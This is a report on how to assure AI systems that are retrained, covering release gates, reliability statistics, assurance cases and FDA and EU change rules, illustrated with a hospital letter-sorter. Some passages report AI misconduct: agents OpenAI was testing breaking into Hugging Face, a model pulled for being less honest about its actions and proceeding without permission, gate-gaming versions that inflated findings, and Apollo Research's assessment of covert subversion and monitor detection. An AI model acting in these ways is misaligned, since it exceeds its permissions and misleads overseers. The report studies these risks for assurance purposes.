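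Continual validation tests each proposed version on simulated data in which there is nothing to find. Testers freeze the version, simulate new datasets for a range of scenarios, such as 36 volunteers of whom 10% drop out, and count the version's false findings on every dataset. The version passes only if the upper bound on its false-positive rate is at most 4.52% in every scenario. Over the system's life, the chance of ever releasing a version above that level is at most 0.5%. These limits keep the false-positive rate of each decision at or below 5%, because 0.0452 + 0.005 × (1 − 0.0452) ≈ 0.05.

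Simulated data are easy to generate, so this gate is much less affected by the shortage of evidence that limits the other gates. The number of datasets it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of updates.

Each gate had 20 runs of ten rounds, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed an update in each round. The table gives the share of runs that released a version with a false-positive rate above 5%, for drug studies and for shopping-app experiments.

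| Gate | Drug studies | Shopping app |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 60% |
| Fixed benchmark of simulated studies | 20% | 0% |
| Test for improved ability to find real effects | 100% | 95% |
| One check of a fixed menu of settings | 0% | 0% |
| Continual validation | 0% | 0% |

The improvement test did no better than having no gate, and it did worse on the shopping app. It favored versions that found more real effects, and the easiest way for a version to do that is to report more findings. One version reached a false-positive rate of 81.7%. The fixed benchmark failed in the drug studies because harmful updates caused problems in scenarios it did not include. The fixed menu was safe but did not allow new ideas, so its ability to find real effects was only 52% and 80% of that of a gate with perfect knowledge, compared with 82% and 96% for continual validation.

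Sun and colleagues also describe a way to avoid retesting after some updates. It applies when the software restricts the agent to a fixed set of calculations and the model only chooses among them. Testers evaluate a worst-case rule that reports a finding whenever any permitted calculation would. If that rule passes, the limit holds whichever calculation the model chooses, so developers can retrain or replace the model without a new test.

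The guarantee covers only the simulated scenarios. In the drug studies, released versions exceeded 5% in 24 of 690 other scenarios, though never by more than 0.8 percentage points. The method also requires realistic simulated cases with known answers, and a hospital would find doctors' letters much harder to simulate than drug trials.

### The price of a strict gate

A release gate that rejects every update prevents all bad releases, so the hospital also needs to know how many good updates its gate blocks and for how long.

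Delaying updates can lower a model's average performance even when its final performance is about the same. In one of Feng, Emerson and Simon's simulations, a developer kept retraining a model on a growing set of records. After 40 time points, sensitivity was about 95% under both BAC and a policy of approving every update. Averaged over the whole period, it was 82.5% under BAC and 92.2% when every update was approved.

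Rationing risk affects small improvements most. Wu and colleagues calculated the chance that an update would pass when its true gain was 0.10 on a scale from −1 to 1 and the test could use at most 512 observations. The chance was 28.7% when every test used a 5% level, but 4.6% for the tenth attempt when risk was rationed. The choice of test partly explains the low figure, but no test at the same level could have exceeded 14.6%. In simulated runs with gains of this size, the system accepted 0.32 useful updates per run with rationing and 1.30 without it.

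In these simulations, rationing the risk reduced the share of runs with at least one mistaken adoption from between 3% and 4% to about 0.2%, but nearly all the mistakes it prevented were adoptions of updates that made no difference. A separate test on numerical calculations compared rationing with a quick screening on eight cases and no confirmation test. With screening alone, 76.5% of runs adopted a harmful update, while none did with rationing. An ordinary 5% test for each update also prevented every error and used slightly fewer resources. Most of the benefit in that test came from confirming updates on fresh data, and rationing the risk added nothing measurable.

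Wu and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a system that rations a fixed lifetime risk allowance and collects limited evidence for each attempt will eventually stop accepting updates, however good the proposals are. To avoid this, the system can gather more evidence for each update, share evidence between updates, or start a new risk allowance, which gives up the lifetime guarantee. BAC's moving window is a compromise of this last kind, because it limits bad approvals in each period rather than over the system's whole life.

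How strict the gate should be depends on how much harm a bad release would do. If the hospital's staff can spot a bad version within a day and restore the old one in five hours, an ordinary 5% test on recent letters may be enough, with an occasional comparison against the best earlier version to catch bio-creep. If a misplaced letter can make a patient miss treatment before anybody notices, the hospital has reason to accept slower progress. It could also apply a strict gate to missed emergencies and a looser one to routine letters that reach the urgent queue, since the two mistakes do very different amounts of harm. A strict gate slows progress less if the hospital has reason, before testing, to believe that a new version is no worse than the old one.

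## Using evidence from earlier versions

Suppose the hospital's old letter sorter handled 1,000 urgent letters over four months and left none in the routine queue. Its retrained replacement has handled 200 urgent letters, also without a failure. If the hospital ignores the old record, the formula for failure-free tests gives a 95% upper bound of about 1.5% on the new version's failure rate. If the hospital counts all 1,200 letters as though one version had sorted them, the bound is about 0.25%.

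The lower figure is safe only if retraining changed nothing that matters. Using the higher one means discarding four months of clean operation, which is impractical for developers who change their systems often. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) note in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle* that self-driving cars change continuously and that repeating a large programme of road tests for every version seems too expensive. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) argue in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* that a record from a slightly different system is still relevant, though a little less so, and that it is hard to work out how much less. Some safety standards avoid the problem by accepting past operation as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions.

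Two methods use the old record without assuming that it fully applies to the new version. Conservative Bayesian inference combines the record with a belief that the new version is no worse. Reliability growth models use the failures of successive versions to estimate a trend in reliability.

### Stating only a few beliefs

Bayesian inference starts from a prior distribution, which spreads an assessor's belief over every possible failure rate, and updates it with test results. Few assessors can justify a complete prior. They might defend being 80% sure that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, but not a precise belief about every value above and below that point. In conservative Bayesian inference, which dates from 2011, assessors state only the beliefs they can defend. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least confidence in the system.

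For a single version, the assessor supplies four inputs:

- the required bound b, such as 1 failure in 1,000 demands
- an engineering goal ε, stricter than b, that the developers were aiming for, such as 1 in 10,000
- the confidence θ, before testing, that they reached the goal, such as 80%
- the number n of demands that the version has handled without a failure

The worst case follows from two choices. The 80% belief in a good system goes exactly on 1 in 10,000, because an even better system would explain a clean run more easily. The other 20% goes just above 1 in 1,000. A system there misses the requirement, but only just, so a clean test is least likely to expose it. The odds that the system meets the requirement are then

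θ ÷ (1 − θ) × ((1 − ε) ÷ (1 − b))^n.

The hospital starts with odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, that the model meets the requirement. After 200 urgent letters without a failure, the odds are 4 × 1.197, or about 4.8 to 1, which is a probability of 82.7%. Reaching 95% takes 1,731 letters without a failure, compared with 2,995 for the ordinary failure-free test. Unlike the ordinary test's 95%, this 95% is the probability that the model meets the requirement, so it is only as sound as the hospital's initial 80%.

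The method is also conservative only about the beliefs that the assessor left open. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, describe its conservatism as "relative, not absolute", because the worst prior depends on the claim, the observations and the statistical model. The formula above assumes that demands are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for doubt about independence, and find that in some scenarios a record without failures justifies less confidence than a record with some failures. This is probably because a few isolated failures are evidence that failures don't come in clusters, which a record without failures doesn't provide.

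### An improved system can be harder to judge

The hospital could reuse the old record by taking what it believes about the old version as its prior for the new one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, show that this is optimistic, even when the assessor is certain that the new software is more reliable.

For example, suppose the hospital thinks the old version is equally likely to fail on 1 letter in 10 or on 1 in 10,000, and is certain that the new version is no worse. If it uses the same two possibilities for the new version, 100 clean letters almost rule out the higher rate, and its confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 rises above 99.99%. But retraining might have reduced a failure rate of 1 in 10 to 2 in 1,000, which is a large improvement, though still inadequate. Because retraining would have removed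 the obvious failures that made a bad system easy to recognise, 100 clean letters would be only weak evidence against that rate, and the hospital's confidence that the new version meets the requirement would be only about 55%.

### Adding a belief that the new version is no worse

Littlewood and colleagues therefore treat the two failure rates as separate unknowns, linked by the assessor's stated confidence φ that the new version's failure rate is no higher than the old one's. Salako and colleagues extended the method to more situations and published formulas for the worst case.

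Suppose the hospital is 80% confident that each version meets the 1-in-10,000 goal, and 90% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one. The table shows a worst case that fits these beliefs and matches Salako and colleagues' formula. It allows for the possibility that the old version was perfect.

| Old version's failure rate | New version's failure rate | Belief before testing | Chance of 1,000 old and 200 new letters without a failure | Belief afterwards |
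|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 70% | 88.7% | 84.7% |
| Zero | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 81.9% | 11.2% |
| Just over 1 in 1,000 | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 30.1% | 4.1% |
| Fails every time | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The new version is worse than the old one only in the second row, which represents the hospital's 10% doubt. The old version's four months of clean operation raise confidence that the new version meets the requirement by two percentage points, from 82.7% to 84.7%.

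A short record from the old version can lower confidence in the new one. If the old version had handled only one letter, its success would rule out the last row, in which the new version is good. Confidence would fall from 82.7% to 80.7%, and the old version would have to handle about 380 letters to bring it back to 82.7%. Salako and colleagues found the same effect in every form of the belief they compared.

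A very long record also lowers confidence. With 10,000 clean letters from the old version, confidence falls to 75.5%, below where the hospital started. Such a record makes a perfect old version more plausible, and in the worst case a perfect old version is followed by an inadequate replacement. The method assumes this worst case because the hospital said only that the new version is 90% likely to be no worse, not when the other 10% applies. Salako and colleagues expect readers to reject the pairing, since experience rarely supports it.

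They illustrate the scale of this with a self-driving car that must have at most one fatal event per 100 million miles. Starting from 90% confidence that the car meets a goal a hundred times stricter, a single system needs 75.5 million miles without a fatality to reach 95% confidence that it meets the requirement. When they added a 95% belief that the new version is no worse than the old one, the old version's record helped most when it was 460 to 530 million miles long, depending on the form of the belief. Beyond about 10 billion old miles, every form of the belief required a very large number of new miles.

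An assessor can add another belief if the evidence supports it. For example, the hospital might state its 90% separately for good and bad old versions. Salako and colleagues tested a belief of this kind. It gave more confidence than most alternatives when the old record was long, but confidence still fell eventually. They warn against choosing whichever form of belief gives the best result.

### An example from August 2026

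*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the method to a self-driving car that operates in one city through winter and then summer. Each demand is a scenario, a short sequence of traffic events. Difficult scenarios, such as those with rain or darkness, make up 14% of scenarios in winter and 9% in summer. The researchers use this difference to justify 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. Their other inputs are the same as in the hospital example.

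With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the reported confidence in the requirement rises from 0.844 to about 0.899 as the number of failure-free winter scenarios increases from 0 to 1,000, and then levels off. The 1,000 winter scenarios are estimated to provide about as much evidence as 120 summer ones.

These figures appear too high. The worst-case confidence cannot exceed the confidence under any permitted prior, and the prior in the table above satisfies all the researchers' stated beliefs. Under that prior, confidence rises from about 0.83 with no winter scenarios to 0.85 with 1,000, peaks at about 0.86 with roughly 2,200, and then declines. The researchers omit their proof, so the source of the difference is unclear. Either way, the effect has the same direction and old evidence adds little.

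In the example, the environment changes but nothing is retrained, and the researchers leave software updates to future work. They could count rainy days before the summer began, but nobody can count the new faults in a retrained model in the same way.

### What could justify the belief for a retrained model

Salako and colleagues give several reasons to believe that a replacement is no worse than the system it replaces. Three concern changes to the system itself. The developers may have used a better method, fixed known defects, or added an independent safeguard. Each has a counterpart in the hospital, but none is easy to apply there.

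A better training method, such as one that uses a larger set of letters with more careful labels, is a reason to believe that new versions will usually be better. But a particular new version could still be unusually poor, or the old one unusually good.

To fix a known defect, the hospital might add training letters that describe emergencies without the word "urgent". Salako and colleagues note that fixes sometimes introduce new bugs, and they limit φ according to how often fixes have reduced reliability in similar circumstances. The hospital would therefore need a history of its own updates and a way to tell whether each one reduced reliability. To claim with 95% confidence that at least 90% of its updates don't reduce reliability, it would need 29 in a row that didn't, which would take almost two and a half years of monthly retraining.

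The argument from an earlier version is strongest when the only change is an added safeguard. Suppose the hospital installs a rule that scans for dangerous symptoms and can only move letters up to the urgent queue. The old system would also have missed any urgent letter that the new one misses, so the miss rate cannot rise. If the hospital also retrains the model, this argument fails, because the new model may miss letters that the old one caught.

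A paired test that finds few negative flips also supports the belief. But with failure rates near 1 in 1,000, both versions are likely to sort every test letter correctly, and then the test cannot show which is more reliable.

Routine retraining provides no such grounds. If the hospital runs the same procedure on a fresh sample of similar letters, neither version has an advantage, so the chance that the new one is no worse is about 50%, ignoring ties. A long clean record lowers that chance, because it suggests that the old version was one of the procedure's better results and will be harder to match.

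A belief of 50% doesn't help here, because when φ is lower than θ, Salako and colleagues' worst-case formula no longer depends on φ, and a longer old record never raises the confidence it gives. The hospital would do better to discard the record. It could also use the record as evidence about its training procedure, but then each version counts as only one observation.

### Treating retraining as a repair

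Conservative Bayesian inference, in the forms above, applies to systems that have not failed, whereas reliability growth models need data on failures. Engineers developed these models for products that are tested, repaired when they fail and tested again, so that failures should become rarer over time. The Jelinski–Moranda model of 1972, one of the earliest for software, assumes that a program starts with a fixed number of faults, that each is equally likely to cause a failure, and that each repair removes exactly one.

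Pan and colleagues propose applying such models to AI by counting retraining as a repair, along with changes to policies and safeguards. They would record every failure as a recurrent event, meaning one that can happen to the same system repeatedly, and relate the failure rate to the model version, tools and data sources in use at the time. A simple version of the model is

expected failures = exposure × exp(α + effect of version + effect of conditions),

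where α sets the starting rate. The effect of the version is the change that remains after the model has allowed for recorded conditions, such as the share of handwritten letters.

Suppose the old sorter misplaced 12 of 3,000 urgent letters and the retrained one misplaced 4 of 2,000. The observed failure rate halved, from 0.4% to 0.2%. But with so few failures, the 95% interval for the ratio of the new rate to the old runs from about 0.16 to 1.55, so the new version could fail about a sixth as often as the old one or about 50% more often. This interval assumes that failures are independent, and it would be wider if they came in clusters.

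### Allowing for clusters in the Californian data

Pan and colleagues' analysis of the Californian disengagement reports shows how much difference that can make. For each company, they modelled the monthly count as

expected disengagements = miles driven × exp(α + β × month).

If β is negative, disengagements per mile are falling. A β of −0.072, for example, means the rate is multiplied by exp(−0.072), or 0.93, each month.

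They first fitted the model as though disengagements were independent. To allow for clustering, they then multiplied each standard error by the square root of the ratio of actual to expected variance, which raised Waymo's from 0.011 to 0.016. The table shows the monthly change in disengagements per mile, with 95% intervals calculated from the larger standard errors.

| Company | Disengagements | Monthly change | 95% interval |
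|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 154 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | −13.6% | −20.4% to −6.2% |
| Zoox | 58 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

Waymo's slope had looked weakly negative, at 1.9 standard errors below zero. After the correction it is only 1.3 below, well within what chance could produce, and Pan and colleagues conclude that monitoring should continue. Cruise's slope is still six standard errors below zero. The correction changed it little because Cruise's counts varied only slightly more than independent events would.

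The data illustrate the method but do not show that retraining made any company's cars safer. The model includes the calendar month but not the software version, so Cruise's improvement could also come from easier routes or a different mix of vehicles. Drivers may also have become more willing to leave the car alone, which would reduce disengagements without improving its driving. The correction widens the margins but does not explain the clusters. An earlier study by Min and colleagues (2022), which modelled individual vehicles, also reported improvement for some of the companies.

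To apply the model to retraining, an operator would need to log which version was running at each failure and how much work each version did.

### A classifier retrained under attack

The closest test of a growth model on a retrained system was done in a laboratory. In *Quantitative Assessment of Machine Learning Reliability and Resilience* (2025), Faddi and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with slightly altered images while they continued to retrain it. According to Pan and colleagues, a failure was a misclassified image in an altered batch, within a stated family of attacks and range of strengths. Faddi's group counted the failures and recorded the classifier's accuracy as retraining went on.

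They then fitted growth models with extra inputs, including the strength and mix of the attacks and the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. These inputs helped the models track the rate at which failures were found. Another model described how performance changed from step to step, since accuracy could fall and later recover as the classifier adapted.

That last result makes it harder to treat retraining as a repair. A classical growth model assumes that each repair leaves the product at least slightly better, but this classifier sometimes got worse before it improved. An operator who released a version during a dip would have released a worse model, even if the long-run trend was upward. The experiment also controlled the attacks, which an operator in the field cannot do.

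Doubts about growth models predate their use on AI. *Good enough reliability models* (2024), a post on the Shape of Code blog, argues that there are too few data to be confident that any of the many proposed models consistently predicts better than another. It says the standard practice in the field is to fit slightly modified models to a few tiny datasets. A follow-up, *Deep dive looking for good enough reliability models* (2025), concludes that no model yet improves on worst-case estimates. These posts are one blogger's reading of the literature, but they are a reason to test any growth model on held-back data before relying on its forecast for the next version.

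### Does a change usually help?

Both methods give the most credit to evidence from earlier versions when changes usually help, or at least do no harm. Salako and colleagues argue that this is true of software changes in general. They accept that a small change can radically reduce reliability, but say this is rare.

The evidence on whether retrained models are better than their earlier versions is mixed, and much depends on what the developers measured. Retraining in Feng's intensive-care study improved the measure it targeted, and most of the updates accepted in Sunaryono's tests were real improvements. But properties that nobody trained for can get worse. Every model that Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned became worse at refusing harmful requests.

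A single φ for the whole update is therefore too coarse. The hospital might reasonably be 90% confident that training on more cardiology letters will not make the model worse at sorting cardiology letters, but it has less reason to be as confident about every other clinic. If the claim covers all clinics, the hospital should use the lower figure.

### After a failure and a fix

The assumption is weakest after a failure. Developers of safety-critical software usually fix the fault and restart the failure-free test from zero. But the fix may not have worked, and the failure is also evidence that the developers were less successful than everyone had thought. An assessment that ignores this may be too optimistic, even though it gives no credit for the demands the system handled before it failed. Salako and colleagues take this point from Littlewood and Wright's *Some Conservative Stopping Rules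 for the Operational Testing of Safety Critical Software* (1997).

The more cautious rule is to keep the failure in the record of the repaired system. This raises the total number of demands needed to support a claim of at most 1 failure in 1,000 from 2,995 to about 4,740. If the hospital's model failed on its 100th urgent letter, the repaired version would need to handle about 4,640 more without a failure.

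The same arithmetic requires too little new evidence if the failure comes late. After a failure on the 2,500th letter, the repaired version would need only about 2,240 more, fewer than if the hospital had started again. This counts the earlier version's 2,499 successes towards the repaired version, which assumes that the repair did no harm. A hospital that repaired its model by retraining, and has no grounds for that assumption, should count the old failure and none of the old successes. It would then need about 4,740 letters without a failure from the new version, which would take 19 months at the current rate of urgent letters. With monthly retraining, no version will last that long. A claim of at most 1 failure in 100 would need about 470, which the hospital could collect in two months if it left the model unchanged.

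## Assurance cases and rules for changing an approved system

The hospital now has a failure rate for its letter sorter, a miss rate for the output checker, a paired comparison with the previous version and a rehearsed rollback. Its board or a regulator will want to know what these results prove together and which will still be valid after the next retraining. Engineers answer such questions with an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. An assurance case about safety is called a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

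Aerospace, rail and nuclear engineers have long written safety cases, but AI developers began doing so recently. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) was an early proposal that developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. The proposal counts fine-tuning as development, so it covers retraining too.

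### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and describes a common structure. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false, evidence is facts such as test results, and an argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim.

For example, the hospital might claim that its sorter leaves at most 1 in 100 urgent letters in the routine queue. Its evidence is a test in which the sorter handled 299 urgent letters without a miss. The argument is that a run this long supports the claim, by the formula for failure-free tests, and that the test letters resemble the ones the sorter will handle. A critic could accept the evidence and still reject the argument, for instance because all 299 letters came from two clinics.

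Some arguments in an assurance case are deductive. For example, a system with no access to outside networks cannot send patients' records to a stranger, however its model behaves. Other arguments generalise from tests. Deductive arguments about the surrounding software often still hold after retraining, but generalisations from tests of the old model rarely do. Lee and colleagues give an example of a developer who judges an updated language model safe because people used two earlier versions safely for over a year and the new one matches their scores on safety benchmarks. This is weak support for a retrained model, since models with equal scores can behave differently on inputs outside the benchmarks.

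### Evidence that expires

Lee and colleagues write that in traditional engineering, a safety case largely settles once engineers have validated the system, until the next design change or certification. The safety case for a model that developers retrain every month never settles, so each piece of evidence needs an expiry condition that states what would make it invalid. A calendar date is a poor condition on its own, because a test from last week may cover a model the hospital has already replaced, while a two-year-old test of the lookup software may still be valid.

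Suppose the hospital claims that at most 1% of urgent letters stay in the routine queue after the checker and the nurses have done their work. In April, the sorter misplaces 4% of urgent letters, the checker passes 20% of those, and the nurses leave 5% of the flagged ones uncorrected. The share that remains is

0.04 × (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 0.0096,

so the claim holds, just. In May the hospital retrains the sorter, and a new test shows that it now misplaces only 3%. If staff update that figure and keep the other two, they get 0.03 × 0.24, or 0.72%, and conclude that patients are safer. But the developers tuned the checker to the old model's errors, and it passes half of the new model's. The true figure is

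0.03 × (0.50 + 0.50 × 0.05) ≈ 0.0158,

or about 1.6%. The model improved and the claim became false. An expiry condition on the checker's miss rate would have prevented the mistake. The table gives conditions for the main parts of the case, following the earlier distinction between facts about a version and facts about what surrounds it.

| Part of the case | Expires when | After the May retraining |
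|---|---|---|
| The test letters resemble current ones | A clinic joins or changes its format, or medical guidance changes | Check the mix of letters and the marking |
| Sorter misplaces 4% | Anyone changes its parameters, prompt or data sources | Measure again |
| Checker passes 20% of errors | Anyone changes the checker or the sorter | Measure again on the new sorter's errors |
| Nurses leave 5% of flagged errors | Staffing, workload or the kind of flagged letter changes | Sample again if the flagged letters look different |
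| Staff can restore the old version in five hours | The record format changes, or the old version goes out of date | Confirm that the old version reads new records |
| Letters go to a nurse if the lookup of test results fails | Anyone changes that software | Keep |

The hospital needs at most three new measurements, and can keep or quickly confirm the rest. It also needs a rule for the days before the new measurements arrive, when the top claim has lost part of its support although nothing has visibly gone wrong. The obvious rule is to keep the April version in service until they arrive.

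### The continuous-evolution pattern

Lee and colleagues offer a reusable argument, which they call the continuous-evolution pattern, for the claim that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The claim names the version and the conditions it covers, and has four supports:

- The developers followed a formal procedure for making the change, with controls over release and rollback.
- The new version shows no statistically significant degradation on safety benchmarks, compared with the previous version or with another system.
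- Safety performance indicators, which are running measurements tied to particular claims, stay within limits that the developers set in advance.
- An audit trail shows that somebody revalidated and approved the updated case.

Each piece of evidence has a timestamp and an automatic link to the version it came from, which makes an expiry condition enforceable.

The second support is too weak as it stands, because a test that finds no statistically significant degradation may be too small to detect any. On the 26 airline tasks in the Princeton study, an update could fail five tasks that the previous version passed, and pass no new ones, without the loss being significant. The hospital should require evidence that any loss is smaller than a stated margin, as in the approval policies described earlier. Lee and colleagues use such a margin in another of their patterns, for systems whose answers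 nobody can mark as right or wrong. The case should also include a comparison with an older version, because small losses can build up over successive updates if each one is compared only with the version before it.

The indicators are hard to use because the failures that matter most are rare. At 5,000 letters a month, with 250 of them urgent, a 1% miss rate leaves two or three urgent letters among roughly 4,750 routine ones. Nurses who reread 200 letters classed as routine each week will find a misplaced urgent one about every ten weeks. If the miss rate doubles, they will find one about every five weeks, but by then the monthly refresh has replaced the version at fault. The hospital would have to watch something more frequent, such as the share of letters that the checker flags, though this is only a rough guide to the miss rate.

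Nobody has yet demonstrated the pattern on a real update. Lee and colleagues' one case study involves no retraining and applies a different pattern to a government system for evaluating tenders, in which GPT-4o replaced one of two human reviewers. On 200 synthetic tenders, the pair that included the model was inconsistent 2.8% of the time and the pair of humans 3.0%. Lee and colleagues set a limit of 5% and concluded that the new arrangement was no worse. But they define the quantity under test as the difference between the two rates, −0.2 points, and then compare the 2.8% with the limit. If the limit applies to the difference, an inconsistency rate of 8% would also have passed.

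### Keeping the case up to date by machine

Updating a case by hand twelve times a year is slow, and two groups have proposed automating part of the work. According to Lee and colleagues, Cârlan and colleagues proposed a management system for dynamic safety cases, which change along with the AI system. It links claims to live measurements so that a change in a measurement shows which claims need revision, and people still do part of the revising. Its developers demonstrated it on a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking ability. Lee and colleagues propose three further tools: one to build cases, one for regulators to check them, and a registry of approved versions.

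*Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) describes the Composable Assurance Framework, which automates more of the decision. Its basic unit is a formal safety assertion, a record with six fields: the property, a description, the metric, the value, the evidence and the context. The evidence field includes a hash of the tested file, which works like the checksum described earlier. Retraining changes the hash, so an assertion about the April model cannot be reused for the May model unnoticed.

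Rules then combine the records as developers combine the components. Zhao's example is a chatbot that looks up answers in a collection of documents. The collection has 8,000 documents rated 95% accurate, and the developers add 2,000 rated 80%. A rule calculates the new rating as a weighted average:

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) ÷ 10,000 = 0.92.

That is reasonable for a set of documents, but nobody can calculate a retrained model's accuracy from its training data this way. Zhao accepts that training can change the kind of claim that makes sense. A dataset either contains personal information or it doesn't, but a model may have memorised some of it, so developers have to attack the trained model and measure how well it resists. Another rule makes every performance score depend on a record that training finished properly. In the example, this means an error measure below 0.05 for the last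 ten passes through the data. Developers need to renew both the attack results and the training record after each retraining.

When one component changes, the framework follows the links between records and rechecks only what depends on that component. This automates the hospital's table, but it works only if the links are complete. If the developers had not recorded that the checker's miss rate depends on the sorter, the program would have reused the 20% figure.

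The combining rules can also be less cautious than they appear. For two voting models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6, Zhao suggests 0.6 as a conservative score for the pair. But if the models fail on different cases, both could be right on as few as 40% of all cases, and a vote between two models cannot settle a disagreement.

At the end of the example, the chatbot is in service and its rate of factual errors rises from 2% to 5% in a sample of 1,000 answers. The policy raises an alarm when the rate reaches 3% and restores the previous version when it exceeds 4%. Zhao suggests that the rate probably rose because of drift, as users had begun to ask about topics the documents barely covered. An older version with older documents would probably do no better. Chance would also trigger some rollbacks. A system with a true error rate of 3% would exceed 4% in about 3% of such samples, or once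 or twice a year with weekly checks.

Zhao built a prototype and walked through this one example chatbot, which shows that the parts fit together but not that they prevent harm. For properties that are hard to measure, such as whether a system behaves ethically, Zhao proposes holding the release until an expert has signed a review. With monthly retraining, the expert would have to do this twelve times a year.

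### OpenAI's safety cases for training

A safety case usually supports the release of a finished system, but OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes using one during training. It says that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring the results of its actions, and a model with tools can do damage during a run. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

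OpenAI's guidelines cover containment, monitoring and alignment training, which teaches a model to act as its developers intend. The rules for maintaining an assurance case are the most relevant to retraining, and 卜 describes them in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Someone from another team looks for weaknesses in the case, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. The run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. If a discovery such as a new security hole might invalidate the case, OpenAI has to activate a plan for pausing every affected run. New knowledge can therefore make the case lapse even if neither the model nor its surroundings have changed.

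The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of models inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI went further in November. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before outside release.

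Since September, OpenAI has cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken and more likely to press on with tasks without asking permission. In this case, a comparison between versions on properties other than accuracy blocked an update.

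On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will put a team of six inside the company for four months to assess four claims about subversion, meaning a model covertly working against its developers' intentions:

- Training did not reward subversion.
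- Strong tests do not provoke it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The first claim is about one training run, so it would need to be reassessed after another run. The third is a record of past use, which is little evidence about a model that nobody has used yet. thezvi objects that the access falls short of an earlier pledge by OpenAI's chief executive to give evaluators the same access as employees.

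### US rules for medical devices

A developer can write and maintain its own assurance case, but for some products it also needs permission to make changes. In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device normally has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get permission for a set of future changes along with the original device. The manufacturer can then make each covered change without a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

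The FDA's official text is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). According to Vecchione's summary, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing, validating and releasing them, and their likely impact. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that guidance of this kind is not legally enforceable, but Congress wrote the underlying power into law in 2022.

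The FDA lets the manufacturer choose the measures, but the manufacturer must state how it will test each change and what result counts as a pass. A plan for the letter sorter might cover monthly retraining on the latest twelve months of letters from the current clinics. Each new version would have to sort 1,000 letters not used in training, and its sensitivity could be no more than 2 points below that of the version the FDA authorised. If a version fails, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release that version. The FDA also wants the manufacturer to assess the combined effect of all the planned changes. Measuring this effect against the original version would reveal small losses that build up over time.

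When a retraining falls outside the plan, the ordinary rule applies, and the developer has to decide whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness and, if so, apply again. This would happen, for example, if an outbreak of disease led the developer to add letters from emergency departments, which the plan does not mention. The plan cannot cover a new intended use, so a sorter that began to suggest treatments would need a new application however well it performed.

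### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has a similar exemption for planned changes. A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is an unplanned change that affects either compliance or the intended purpose. Under Article 43, changes to a high-risk system that keeps learning in service, and to its performance, do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

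The provider can therefore release an unplanned retraining without a new assessment if the system keeps its purpose and still complies, because the change is then not substantial. The provider makes that judgement first, and for most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including the triage of emergency patients, it also carries out any new assessment itself. Under the American scheme, the FDA reviews the plan before the manufacturer can rely on it.

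The Act requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity but sets no minimum scores. Providers must state a system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in its instructions. Retraining can therefore put compliance in doubt if accuracy falls below the stated figure, or make the instructions out of date if it rises. Providers must also monitor their systems after sale and keep logs that help identify substantial modifications. For systems that keep learning, they must reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later learning.

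A hospital that buys a high-risk system and substantially modifies it, for example by fine-tuning the model for a purpose the supplier never assessed, legally becomes the provider and takes on these duties, even if it did not intend to. The duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover.

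### Aircraft and industrial safety systems

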